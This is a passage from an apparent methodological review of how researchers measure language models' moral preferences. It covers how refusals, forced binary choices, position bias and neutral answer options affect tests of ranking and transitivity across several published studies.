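Discarding refusals is harmless if a model declines at random. In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) report that refusals were far from random. They wrote 460 dilemmas, translated them into 107 languages and varied who was at risk by species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. GPT-3 refused 12.1% of the time and newer models refused more. Models gave definite answers about species and the number of lives but avoided sensitive topics such as gender.

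Gender was also the dimension most closely correlated with a model's overall distance from human answers (0.87). A survey that discards refusals would therefore lose answers on the dimension that best separates the models. Some researchers, including Jin and colleagues, suppress refusals instead. In the study by Jin and colleagues, this reduced refusals but did not eliminate them, and the resulting choices were closer to human ones. The suppression may have changed the models' choices as well as their willingness to answer, so this result does not establish that the models held those preferences all along.

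When a researcher records refusals as ties, whether a model's ranking stays consistent can depend on how many comparisons the model refuses. Suppose a model saves two women over either one woman or one man, but refuses to choose between one woman and one man. Recording that refusal as a tie gives a consistent ranking. A second model might also refuse to choose between two women and one man, because the groups differ in gender. Recording both refusals as ties then gives two ties and one strict preference, which violates transitivity. Yet the two models may value lives in the same way and differ only in which questions they refuse.

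*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* handles non-choices by asking again. Its MoralLens framework sorts the reasons that models give in 640 dilemmas of the Moral Machine type. The study's formal definition of a decision includes "NoChoice", but the researchers repeated the question, up to ten attempts in all, until the model gave a reason and a choice in the right format.

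Asking again is a sensible way to handle formatting errors, which caused more failures than refusals did. For refusals, asking again gives the same shares on average as discarding them, but it leaves no gaps in the data set, so a reader who sees only the choices cannot tell which questions the model had refused. A model that refuses nine times out of ten will still answer within ten attempts 65% of the time.

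Most models in MoralLens needed fewer than two attempts per scenario on average, which limits the problem but does not rule it out. A model could still average below two if almost half of its replies failed, or if it answered most dilemmas on the first attempt but needed many attempts on a few.

The reasons a model gives can show something close to a tie where the decision data record a choice. For example, a model may consider the lives equal, say that it will choose at random and then name a group. The 16 categories of reasons include "Pick Randomly" and "Egalitarianism". Reasons based on duties and rights rather than outcomes were most common in dilemmas about gender. The researchers suggest this is because discussions of gender emphasize fairness and non-discrimination. Their explanation would fit the finding of Jin and colleagues, since the same concern for equality could make one model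 refuse and lead another, if pressed, to choose while explaining that both lives matter equally.

### Refusals that hide an answer

A refusal can also look like a moral position. In 2025 Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported that o1-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, gave more utilitarian replies to two dilemmas than GPT-4o, which answers without reasoning first. In the trolley problem, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push someone off a bridge into the trolley's path. The utilitarian choice is to pull the lever in the first case and push the person in the second.

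Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the study with newer reasoning models and varied the question. The original prompt named the trolley problem without describing it and asked "Should I pull the lever?" GPT-4o gave these replies, out of 100 for each version:

| Version of the trolley question | Yes | No | Refusal or no clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: case named, "Should I…?" | 14% | 17% | 69% |
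| "No or Yes" in place of "Yes or No" | 14% | 14% | 72% |
| Case described in full | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| "Is it morally permissible…?" | 99% | 0–1% | 0–1% |

GPT-4o's low rate of utilitarian answers came mostly from replies that made no choice. Himmelreich attributes these to the request for advice in "Should I…?", which may trigger a safety refusal. But the non-choices disappeared in the third row's version, which kept the request for advice and described the problem instead of naming it. They seem to have required both a request for advice and a dilemma that the prompt named without describing.

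No recording rule would have recovered the later answers from the original replies. Discarding the non-choices leaves 14 yeses out of 31, or 45%. Splitting them equally gives 48.5%, and counting only explicit yeses gives 14%. Each figure suggests a model that is divided or opposed, yet the same model says yes almost every time when the question changes. The missing answers evidently did not resemble the given ones, as discarding requires. (Kidney allocation experiments test that assumption with people.)

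GPT-4o's 100% on the fully described "Should I…?" question is better evidence of how it ranks the two acts than the 99% figure, because "permissible" is a weaker word than "should". Someone who thinks the two options equally good, or impossible to compare, could call both permissible. In the footbridge dilemma, GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, said yes to "Should I push?" in at most 7% of replies under each of three versions, but called pushing permissible in 92%. Its answers are erratic, though, since it also said yes to the trolley question when Himmelreich reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no".

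The order of the answer words affected how often the reasoning model o3-mini refused to answer the footbridge dilemma. It refused 86% of the time when the prompt offered "Yes or No", and 52% when it offered "No or Yes". Noes made up the difference, rising from 12% to 46%. When Himmelreich described the case in full, o3-mini stopped refusing and said yes 71% of the time. A researcher who had used only the original "Yes or No" prompt and discarded refusals would have reported two yeses out of fourteen answers, or 14%.

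GPT-4o's answers also changed over time. It answered yes to the original trolley question 30% of the time on 5 March 2026 and 14% of the time nine days later, although the model version had not changed. This may be because OpenAI altered a safety filter that runs outside the model. If so, some recorded refusals come from the filter rather than the model, and repeating the question a week later could change which pairs are missing. Himmelreich concludes that researchers must analyze non-answers instead of excluding them.

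Free text offers another check on how often models avoid a choice. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, models stated a decision in their own words, without a scale or a list of options, and two other models classified the replies. Both classifiers found a clear decision in 97.5% of about 23,000 replies. They never assigned the same reply to opposite sides. All 159 of their disagreements concerned whether the model had decided at all. So on these well-known dilemmas recent models rarely hedged, even when the format left them free to do so, and the few errors fell on the boundary between a choice and a non-choice. That boundary is also the one that matters for counting ties and refusals. (The main set of dilemmas excludes the two veterinary cases that triggered refusals, so the figure may be somewhat flattering.)

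### What the surveys reveal about transitivity

None of the surveys above that report refusals also measured transitivity, and most could not have. In MoralChoice each action belongs to a single scenario, so no three actions are all compared with one another. Himmelreich's two dilemmas and the twenty in the yes-no study have the same limitation. The Moral Machine replications report how much each attribute, such as age, changes the chance of being spared. They build groups at random, so two groups are seldom both compared with the same third group.

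Jin and colleagues use dilemmas about age with three levels, for example girls, women and elderly women, and their dilemmas about status and fitness also have three. Three levels are enough to reveal a cycle, but the paper reduces each dimension to one percentage, which can conceal it. Suppose a model spares girls over women, women over elderly women, and elderly women over girls. It favors the younger side in two of three comparisons, or 67%. A model that consistently ranks women first, girls second and elderly women last gets the same percentage.

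A reader can still estimate how many triples a set of refusals would remove, but the overall valid response rate is a poor guide. Suppose a researcher asks about each pair ten times and reports a valid response rate of 50%. If the refusals are spread at random across all replies, 99.9% of pairs receive at least one answer and almost every triple is complete. If the model instead always answers a random half of the pairs and always refuses the rest, 12.5% of triples are complete by the r³ formula. If it refuses by topic, the remaining triples may contain no comparison of men with women.

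Counts of refusals for each pair would distinguish these cases, but none of the surveys that report refusals gives such counts for items that recur across pairs. Takemoto reports refusal rates by model, Vida and colleagues by model and language, and the persona study by model and persona. Himmelreich's breakdown by dilemma and wording is the most detailed, but it covers only two pairs, which have no item in common.

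Wasson and colleagues measured transitivity and list each triple that violated it, for every model, level of severity and order of presentation. For Llama 4 at the highest level of severity, one triple of moral principles failed in both orders, and a second failed only when the options were swapped. At the next level, a different triple failed in each order. The list shows which inconsistencies persist and which depend on the order of the options. But the researchers read the probabilities of two permitted answers, so they have no written refusals to compare with the violations.

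Chawla and colleagues' design would suit a combined report. They asked about every pair of their Moral Machine items in both orders and with four wordings, and sampled each version several times, so every pair has the same number of attempts. Listing the number of valid answers next to the number of attempts would show which comparisons a model avoids, whether rewording the question gets the model to answer, and which triples are missing as a result.

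## Studies that force an answer

Unlike the surveys that report refusals, studies that measure transitivity usually force the model to choose between two options. The model must name one even if it rates them as equal or treats them as incomparable. The researcher then has to decide whether some of the choices reflect ties or incomparability rather than preferences.

### Instructions and label probabilities

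Mazeika and colleagues rely on telling the model to reply with only "A" or "B", ask each question repeatedly, and count the replies. Wasson and colleagues instead use the model's rescaled probabilities for the labels "1" and "2", and ignore every other *token* (a word or part of a word) the model could have written first.

Reading the probabilities gives an exact value from a single question, while sampling twenty replies gives a value only to the nearest five percentage points. The method works only if the developer reveals the probabilities, which ruled out Anthropic's Claude. It also measures the model's answer before any reasoning, and Wasson and colleagues note that models allowed to elaborate first have reached different conclusions.

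### A scale built from forced answers

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models on 500 outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid striking the Earth. They asked each model which outcome it would prefer. Few of the outcomes are moral wrongs, so the study matters here mainly for its method.

In the version published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, Mazeika and colleagues report collecting twenty replies per pair, ten in each order. The 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, of which they used 8,965, or about 7%, to build the scale. They chose the first pairs at random, then favored pairs that looked close based on the answers so far, and outcomes they had rarely compared.

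They then fitted a *Thurstonian* model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a normal distribution with its own mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the language model picks x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of choices on pairs held out of the fitting. For a simulated model that answered at random, they predicted 50.3%.

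The formula gives one half only when the two means are equal. An even split between x and y therefore brings their means closer together, whether the model was indifferent, could not compare them or was following a habit.

Forcing an answer also makes completeness hard to test, because a model can never leave a pair unranked. Mazeika and colleagues measure decisiveness instead. Their *average confidence* is the share of replies that favor the more popular option, averaged over pairs, so a split of 18 to 2 counts as 90% and a split of 10 to 10 as 50%. A model that always answers "A" scores 50%, the same as one whose replies split evenly on every pair. GPT-4o scored 90.3%. They interpret the higher scores of larger models as a form of emerging completeness, but add that decisive answers could still be random arrangements.

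### How even splits enter the cycle rate

Mazeika and colleagues tested transitivity by sampling triples at random and estimating the probability of a cycle. This probability fell steeply as models became more capable, to below 1% for the largest. Neither version of the paper explains how the estimate treats pairs with a 10–10 split. Both refer to an appendix for the calculation, but that appendix covers robustness checks in the first version and the study's limitations in the second.

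Even splits could be common enough to matter. Given GPT-4o's average confidence, up to 19% of pairs could be even splits if its answers were unanimous on every other pair. If those splits were spread at random, nearly half of all triples would contain at least one.

The simulated random model offers a clue. Mazeika and colleagues give the logarithm of its cycle probability as −0.484, without stating the base. In base 10 this is 33%. (A natural logarithm would make it 62%, which is higher than any of the rules below would give.) Twenty coin flips split exactly evenly 17.6% of the time, so the expected rate for random answers depends on what the researchers do with even splits:

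| Treatment of 10–10 splits | Expected rate for random answers |
|---|---|
| Record a tie, count only cycles | 14% |
| Break the tie at random, count cycles | 25% |
| Record a tie, count cycles and mixed violations | 32% |
| Record a tie, count every violation of transitivity | 40% |

The published figure is closest to the one the third rule gives. If Mazeika and colleagues used that rule, their "cycles" include triples in which x ≻ y and y ≻ z but x and z are tied, and the largest models' low rates are more impressive than they would be if only true cycles were counted. This inference rests on one number, and checking the released code could confirm or refute it. Read as a base-10 logarithm, GPT-4o's figure of −1.61 is about 2.5%, so GPT-4o was not among the models below 1%.

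### Does "always A" mean "equal"?

If a model always answers "A", order averaging gives every pair a score of one half. Mazeika and colleagues argue that it is correct to treat these pairs as ties, because models have learned to express indifference by always picking one letter when the format does not let them state it.

They give three pieces of evidence. In a sample of pairs where a model's confidence was below 70%, GPT-4o tended to favor "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favored "B". Across many models, utilities fitted to order-averaged data predicted held-out choices markedly better than utilities fitted without averaging. When choosing between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders, but it picked the money in both orders when they raised the sum to $10,000 and the car in both orders when they lowered it to $1,000.

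A position bias unrelated to indifference would produce all three results. The car example still shows that GPT-4o's answers depend on what it is offered, and it makes sense that position matters most when two options are close.

Suppose a model prefers x to y with strength d, and being listed first adds a fixed amount b to an option's score. The model then picks x with probability σ(d + b) when x comes first and σ(d − b) when x comes second, where σ again converts a score difference into a probability. If d is small compared with b, the model nearly always picks the first option. If d is much larger than b, it picks x in both orders. GPT-4o could therefore have a mild preference for the car over $3,000 that is too weak to overcome its tendency to pick the first option, and preferences at $1,000 and $10,000 that are strong enough to overcome it.

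The improvement in fit has the same explanation. When a model chooses by position, the winner depends on which outcome the researchers listed first, which no utility scale can predict. Averaging removes this error whether the model was indifferent or had a preference too weak to override its position bias.

Averaging can also hide a weak preference. With d = 1 and b = 3, the model picks x 98% of the time when x comes first and 12% when it comes second. The average is 55%, but without the habit the model would pick x 73% of the time. A researcher who has the label probabilities can recover the 73% by averaging the *log-odds*, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), over the two orders. Counts of replies are less useful for this, because ten identical replies in one order give infinite log-odds.

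A smaller change in the sum of money would test the argument better. If GPT-4o were exactly indifferent between $3,000 and the car, it should choose the money at $3,100 and the car at $2,900, whichever option comes first. If GPT-4o has a weak preference that is masked by a habit of answering "A", it should keep answering "A" over a range of sums, and that range should narrow when a different format weakens the habit. Incomparability also predicts a range, but that range should persist when the format changes. The three published sums are too far apart to distinguish these cases.

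In the conference version, Mazeika and colleagues add that order effects do not make preferences unsuitable for building a utility scale, and that what matters is whether the scale predicts well after averaging. This is a reasonable defense of averaging as a way to build a scale. It does not establish that a pair with an average of one half is a tie. (Other researchers have since retested the study's comparisons of lives in different countries with a neutral option.)

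### Forced choices between moral wrongs

Wasson and colleagues asked about moral wrongs directly. They used seven principles (physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity) from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of what people base moral judgments on. For each principle they chose six violations, each described in one sentence, and sorted them into six blocks by severity. In the fourth block, for example, a woman swerves her car to run over a squirrel (physical care), and a coach's wife sponsors a bake sale for her husband's rival team (loyalty).

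Each block contains seven violations, which make 21 pairs. The researchers presented every pair in both orders to five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all run without reasoning. This gave 60 complete sets of choices (5 models × 6 blocks × 2 orders).

| Test | Sets that passed, of 60 |
|---|---|
| One order fits every pair at least half the time | 36 |
| One order fits every pair at least 90% of the time | 8 |
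| Some mixture of orders reproduces the probabilities | 13 |

The 36 sets are far more than chance would produce, because only 0.24% of the roughly two million ways to answer 21 pairs with strict choices fit a single order. The 90% test is hard to pass because one hesitant pair is enough to fail it. A model that always followed one order, and had an independent 97% chance of being decisive on each pair, would pass only about half the time. GPT-5.2 accounted for six of the eight passes. DeepSeek V3.2 had a single order in nine of its twelve sets but never passed the 90% test.

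Reversing the order of presentation usually changed the result. Each model has two sets per block, one for each order, which makes 30 comparisons. The ranking or the list of violations differed between the two orders in 26 of them.

### Why the labels held nearly all the probability

The labels "1" and "2" together averaged 99.99% of the returned probability for GPT-5.2, Grok and DeepSeek, 98.9% for Gemini and 98.4% for Llama 4. Gemini sometimes assigned probability to "Both" or "Neither", but never more than 0.074%. Wasson and colleagues were therefore justified in ignoring other tokens.

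The figures are not evidence that the models rarely rank two wrongs as equal or incomparable. The prompt asked for only a number, and developers train chat models to follow such instructions. A model that followed the instruction would put nearly all the probability on "1" and "2" whether it had a firm ranking, was indifferent or could not compare the wrongs. The 0.074% on "Both" therefore measures how likely the model was to break the instruction in that way, not how often it would have answered "equal" if the prompt had allowed it.

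The label probabilities are more informative, but they are as ambiguous as a count of replies. A probability near 0.5 does not necessarily mean a tie, and a probability near 1 could come from strong position bias.

A researcher could test whether the total probability on the labels carries any information about ties by presenting the same sentence as both situations, so that neither can be worse. If the labels still held 99.99% of the probability, this would show that a high total is compatible with a tie. Wasson and colleagues do not report such a control.

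The averages could also hide a few refusals. Each model answered 252 prompts (126 pairs in two orders). Llama 4's missing 1.6% could be spread over all of them or come from about four prompts on which the labels received almost nothing. For GPT-5.2, Grok and DeepSeek, the missing share is too small to include even one complete refusal.

The mixture test also excludes ties. In the version Wasson and colleagues use, two wrongs have exactly equal utility with probability zero, so every order in the mixture is strict. An even split can pass the test, but it counts as two groups of strict orders with equal weight.

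### Averaging over orders and over scenarios

Wasson and colleagues also tested how averaging before looking for a ranking affects the result. For each model and each pair of principles, they averaged the twelve probabilities from the six blocks and two orders. Four of the five models then passed both the single-order test and the mixture test. All four ranked violations of physical care as the worst and violations of loyalty as the least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking did not match any of the model's twelve separate sets. Gemini passed the mixture test on its averages, although it had failed the test in all twelve sets.

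They call this an *aggregation artifact*. Part of it follows from the mathematics. If several sets of probabilities each come from a mixture of orders, their average does too, so averaging cannot make a model fail the mixture test if it passes in every set. But averaging can turn failures into a pass. For example, a model might choose a over b, b over c and c over a, each 80% of the time, in one set and make the opposite choices 80% of the time in another. Both sets are cycles, but the averages are all one half, which passes both the mixture test and the single-order test.

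Averaging can change the result of the single-order test in either direction. In an example from Wasson and colleagues, P(xy), P(yz) and P(xz) are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 in one set, which fits the order xyz, and 0.2, 0.9 and 0 in another, which fits yzx. The averages are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, which form a cycle even though neither set contains one.

This is a less direct challenge to Mazeika and colleagues than it appears, because the two studies average different things. Mazeika and colleagues, who treat averaging as a way to recover hidden indifference, combine two presentations of the same pair, and swapping the options gives the model no reason to change its preference. Wasson and colleagues also combine six blocks with different wrongs in them, and a model may reasonably judge an insult worse than a theft in one block and less bad in another.

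The averages over both orders and blocks therefore do not show how much of the artifact comes from averaging over orders. Wasson and colleagues have published all 60 sets of probabilities, so a researcher could average over only the two orders and test the resulting 30 sets.

Researchers should average over orders because position alone can produce a cycle. Suppose a model ranks c above b and b above a, with a difference of 1 between neighbors, and being listed first adds 1.5 to an item's score. If the researcher always lists the items in the order a, b, c, the model picks a over b and b over c, because the 1.5 outweighs a difference of 1. It picks c over a, because the difference there is 2. These choices form a cycle even though the model's underlying ranking is transitive. Averaging the two orders removes the cycle, so some of the violations in the separate sets may come from position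 rather than from moral judgment.

Removing a cycle in this way still does not make the model indifferent. The fourth block contains a useful example. In the original order, Grok ranked running over the squirrel as the worst of the seven wrongs, eating pizza off a dead body as second and the rival team's bake sale as last. With the options swapped, the squirrel fell to sixth and the pizza to last, while the bake sale rose to third. If order effects expressed indifference, Grok would have to regard deliberately running over a squirrel and sponsoring a bake sale as about equally wrong. A position habit seems a much more plausible explanation. (The rankings reveal only which option was more probable, so the averaged probability for this pair need not be close to one half.)

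The averaged ranking may still be meaningful even though no separate set matches it. Swapping two neighbors makes two rankings of seven items differ, so small errors in each set could hide a stable tendency. People who rated the scenarios also judged the physical-care violation more severe than the loyalty violation in every block. The four models' agreement about the worst and least bad violations could therefore reflect a real response to severity, although it would not establish that they rank the principles themselves that way.

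### Cycles from several orderings

Chawla and colleagues propose that cycles in forced answers can also arise when a model has several rankings, each consistent, and switches between them from one reply to the next. Majority votes can produce cycles in the same way, even if every voter's ranking is transitive. The proposal describes the model's behavior, and Chawla and colleagues do not claim to have found separate rankings inside it.

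In one study, researchers tested seven open-weight models on four sets of 50 items. One set came from the Moral Machine and asked which of two people a self-driving car should sacrifice. The researchers labeled the options with randomly chosen letters and discarded any reply that did not name one of the two. Another set, made up of jokes, came with human ratings, and they removed every "neither funnier" answer from those ratings too.

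They first tested whether noise around a single ranking could explain the results. Their test uses *strong stochastic transitivity*, which requires that if a model picks i over j 70% of the time and j over k 80% of the time, it picks i over k at least 80% of the time. The models violated this requirement by more than chance would explain. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

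Failing this test does not by itself rule out the utility model of Mazeika and colleagues, which allows some outcomes to have noisier utilities than others. Suppose x, y and z have mean utilities of 3, 2 and 0, and standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 10. The utility model then predicts that x is chosen over y almost always but over z only 62% of the time, which violates the strong condition even though the mean utilities put the outcomes in a single order. A true cycle would rule out the utility model, because its Thurstonian formula always gives the outcome with the higher mean a probability above one half.

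Chawla and colleagues still found violations when they looked at one wording and one order of presentation at a time, so the violations did not arise only from combining different prompts. A position habit could still explain them, since it can create cycles when the order is fixed, as in the example of a, b and c above. Averaging the two orders within each wording would deal with both problems.

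To look for several rankings, they extended their model of scores and coin flips, which is a version of the Bradley–Terry model. In the extended model, each reply uses ranking k with probability πₖ, so the probability of picking i over j is

P(i ≻ j) = Σₖ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ)].

Each ranking has its own scores θ and its own probability α of a coin flip. The study allowed up to five rankings and reported an effective number of rankings, which is 1 if one ranking has all the weight and rises as the weight spreads out.

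| Moral Machine choices by | Effective number of rankings |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 |
| People | 2.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 |

In the human data, a ranking that favors children and pregnant women had 59% of the weight. A second ranking had 26% and favors law-abiding people of high status, such as doctors and executives, at the expense of children and pregnant women. Gemma 4 31B's single ranking resembled the first human ranking (correlation 0.68). The extended model generally predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ranking did, with the largest gains on the Moral Machine and on a factual task about the half-lives of atoms.

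The gains suggest that the inconsistencies have a structure, but several results count against treating each ranking as a separate set of moral values. One ranking was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's choices on the Moral Machine, yet those choices violated strong stochastic transitivity under every wording and order. Several rankings were also needed to describe models' answers to factual questions. OLMo 3 7B had an effective number of 4.9 rankings when comparing the populations of American cities, which Chawla and colleagues attribute to persistent confusion about particular items. DeepSeek-R1's effective number on the Moral Machine, also 4.9, is close to the limit of five, and the method recovered rankings less reliably in simulations that used five. The fit for Qwen 2.5 also had technical problems.

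The proposal also conflicts with the results of Wasson and colleagues. Any probabilities the extended model can produce would pass their mixture test, because drawing a complete ranking at random can produce both Bradley–Terry choices and coin flips. Yet 47 of their 60 sets failed. The order of the options may explain the difference, since Wasson and colleagues tested each order separately, whereas Chawla and colleagues fitted their rankings to replies pooled over both orders and four wordings. Pooling alone could create the appearance of several rankings if each wording produced a different one.

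Asking about several pairs within one conversation would test the proposal more directly. If a model uses one ranking throughout a conversation, its answers should contain few cycles, even if the ranking changes in the next conversation. If it draws a new ranking for every question, cycles should also appear within a conversation. Asking each question in a separate conversation cannot distinguish these cases, and forced answers cannot show whether a model that seems to switch between two rankings would have called the options equal.

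## Experiments that add a neutral option

When a model is forced to choose between two options, its answer cannot show whether it would have called them equal. To find out, researchers usually give the model the same comparison in two formats, one with only the two options and one that adds a neutral option such as "no preference". If nothing else changes, any systematic difference between the answers comes from the format.

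Adding a neutral option without changing anything else takes care. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026), models answer questions about a described user. The description and the alternatives are the same with and without the neutral option, and only the instruction line and the menu of answers change. The researchers also had to replace their usual system message (the standing instructions a model receives before the question), because its instruction to pick exactly one option would contradict a menu with an indifferent answer. Some descriptions state that the user is indifferent, for example between vivid and muted finishes, so the researchers know when the neutral answer is correct. Researchers who ask about moral wrongs seldom have such a way to check the neutral answer.

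### Lives in eleven countries

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) used this design to test a finding from forced choices that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. GPT-4o compared saving a person from one country with saving a person from another. It rated its preference on either a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle or a four-point scale without the midpoint. The researchers presented each of the 55 possible pairs of eleven countries three times in each order, which gave 330 ratings per scale. They converted the ratings to numbers between 0 and 1 and averaged them for each country.

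On the five-point scale, GPT-4o chose "No preference" in 100% of comparisons, so every country scored exactly 0.50. On the four-point scale, the countries' scores formed a hierarchy.

Position bias alone cannot explain the hierarchy, because asking in both directions cancels it out. Chance is harder to rule out, and Khan and colleagues report no significance test. Each country's score averages 60 ratings. If GPT-4o had picked at random between the two "somewhat" answers, the highest and lowest scores would typically differ by about 0.07.

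The change of scale might also have an effect separate from that of the midpoint. In another experiment, Khan and colleagues had five models rate job applicants' cover letters on scales of four, five and six points, and the number of points affected the ratings on five of six cultural dimensions. The shifts were small, though, and far short of a move to complete neutrality. The same models expressed preferences between cover letters on a five-point scale that offered "No preference", so they do not always choose the midpoint when it is available.

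Khan and colleagues averaged ratings instead of fitting utilities as Mazeika and colleagues had in the original study. They also compared lives only one to one, so their scores cannot confirm or correct the original estimates of how many lives in one country the model would trade for one in another. Averaging would also have hidden any cycle in the model's preferences among the countries.

### An artifact or a weak lean

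Khan and colleagues conclude that the hierarchy is largely an artifact of forcing the model to choose, and that the model constructs its response for the format rather than reporting a stable preference. An opposing reading is that GPT-4o has weak preferences that the neutral option hides. Suppose it answers "no preference" whenever its preference between two countries is weaker than some threshold. If all its preferences are that weak, it will be neutral on every question that has a midpoint and still produce a hierarchy on the scale without one. The experiment therefore cannot rule out weak preferences.

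Some evidence suggests that forced choices about countries are orderly, at least in other models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to the forced choices of seven models. For a set of outcomes about countries, the utilities predicted 93.4% of held-out choices on average, and the models passed the paper's transitivity checks. Random choices would be less predictable, but a model that regarded all countries as equal and broke ties by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order, would be just as predictable. Judging by the paper's title, though, these preferences fail to become incentives.

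Rewording the question would help separate a lean from an effect of framing. *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* (2026) proposes the formula P = σ((θ ± m)/s), where θ is the lean, m is the language model's susceptibility to framing and s sets how decisive the language model is. As with position bias, averaging the log-odds over two opposite framings cancels m and leaves θ/s as a measure of the lean. If the country hierarchy came from the wording of one prompt, the estimated lean should shrink towards zero or change direction as the wording varies.

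A lean toward one country that persists when the question is reworded might still only break ties. Varying the number of lives would test whether the lean affects the model's answers when a neutral option is available. Suppose the model is asked to compare 100 lives in one country with 105 in another on the five-point scale. A model that values all lives equally should choose the 105, whichever country they are in. A model with a hidden lean might choose the 105 when they are in the favored country and answer "no preference" otherwise. If the model answers "no preference" even to 100 lives against 200, it is probably declining to compare nationalities rather than judging them equal.

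### Sixteen values, with and without neutral answers

Mahajan and colleagues added neutral answers to a comparison of models' stated values with their choices. They used 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, which earlier researchers had drawn from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI. The 24 models answered abstract questions about which of two values should take priority, and they chose between two actions in 3,000 dilemmas. Each choice counted as a win for the values that supported the chosen action. Each set of answers gives a ranking of the values, and the researchers compared the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

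| Abstract questions | Dilemmas | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varies widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced | Higher; about 0.7 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

When the abstract questions allowed neutral answers, models gave them between 48.2% and 100% of the time. Mahajan and colleagues discarded these answers before ranking the values.

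An invented example with four values shows how discarding can raise the correlation. In the dilemmas, a model ranks truthfulness first, then privacy, respect and creativity. In the abstract questions, it firmly puts truthfulness above respect and creativity, and puts both privacy and respect above creativity. It is undecided between truthfulness and privacy, and between privacy and respect. Forced to answer, it happens to pick privacy over truthfulness and respect over privacy. Truthfulness, privacy and respect then win two comparisons each, and the correlation with the dilemma ranking is 0.77. (The forced answers also contain a cycle: truthfulness over respect, respect over privacy, privacy over truthfulness.)

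If the model can give neutral answers on the two undecided pairs and the researcher discards those answers, only the firm answers count. Truthfulness wins both of its comparisons, privacy wins its only one, respect wins one of two, and creativity wins none of three. The correlation rises to 0.95 and the cycle disappears, although the model's values have not changed.

The example also shows a weakness of the method. Privacy now shares first place because of a single win, against the lowest-ranked value. A win rate counts every win equally, regardless of the opponent, and discarding leaves values with different sets of opponents.

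Neutral answers can leave very few decisive ones. Mahajan and colleagues asked each model 1,200 questions, covering each of the 120 pairs of values in both orders and with five wordings. At the lowest neutrality rate, 48.2%, about 620 decisive answers remain, or five per pair. At 90%, there is one per pair. The researchers left out models with neutrality rates above 99%, but a model just below that limit would have only about 12 decisive answers, too few to link all 16 values in one ranking, which takes at least 15 comparisons.

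The same problem probably explains much of the collapse when the dilemmas also allow neutral answers. Some models, including versions of Mistral's 8-billion-parameter model, gave neutral answers to nearly all the dilemmas. If a model picks a side in only 2% of them, its second ranking is based on about 60 choices. A ranking based on so few choices is mostly noise, and two unrelated rankings of 16 items often have a correlation as low as −0.3 or as high as 0.3. A correlation near zero is therefore weak evidence that a model acts against its stated values.

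The answer format also affected a comparison between models. Among 16 models with a published capability score, more capable models had higher correlations when only the abstract questions allowed neutral answers (0.58, p = 0.02). When no questions allowed neutral answers, there was no such relationship (−0.2, p = 0.47).

Discarding the neutral pairs might not account for the whole rise in correlation from 0.2 to 0.7. The versions with neutral answers ask which value should take priority when the two conflict, whereas the original forced protocol includes questions such as which value is "more important to uphold". If the baseline kept the original wording, the new wording could have contributed to the rise. A researcher could check this by removing from the forced answers only the pairs on which the model was neutral in the other format. If the correlation then rises by the same amount,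 discarding is enough to explain it.

### "Equal" and "depends" as answers

Mahajan and colleagues offered two neutral answers, which in one version of the abstract question were "They should be weighted equally" and "It depends / I cannot decide". The neutrality rate combines the two, although they have different consequences for a ranking.

Of the two neutral answers, only "weighted equally" can contradict the model's other answers, because it is a tie. "It depends / I cannot decide" does not show whether the model could rank privacy and truthfulness if it were given the details of the situation. Neither answer means that the values cannot be compared, so a model that treated them as incomparable would probably have to choose "It depends / I cannot decide" as well.

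"Depends" is often a sensible reply to a question about abstract values. It is a less natural reply to a dilemma, which supplies details that the abstract question lacks. Missing context therefore does not easily explain why some models remained neutral on nearly all the dilemmas.

The meaning of "equal" also changed between the two tasks. In the dilemmas, the option read "Both actions are equally valid/invalid". Someone who thinks both actions are permissible might choose this while still thinking one is better. A researcher who recorded that answer as a tie would miss the preference.

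Models differed in which neutral answer they favored. Qwen-3-8B mostly answered "depends", while Gemma-3-4B answered "equal" in about 70% of cases. Both models have high neutrality rates, but Qwen's answers would leave most pairs unranked and so hardly test transitivity. Gemma's answers, if recorded as ties, could violate transitivity many times.

A high rate of neutral answers might also mean that models take any way out of a hard question, though evidence from problems with correct answers suggests otherwise. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) offered four models a "none of the above" option in selection problems. No model chose it when one of the other options was correct. When none was correct, GPT-5.2 chose it 61% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 3%, so both used it too rarely. This result may not carry over to moral questions, because developers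 train models to avoid taking sides on them.

### Perfect transitivity without a ranking

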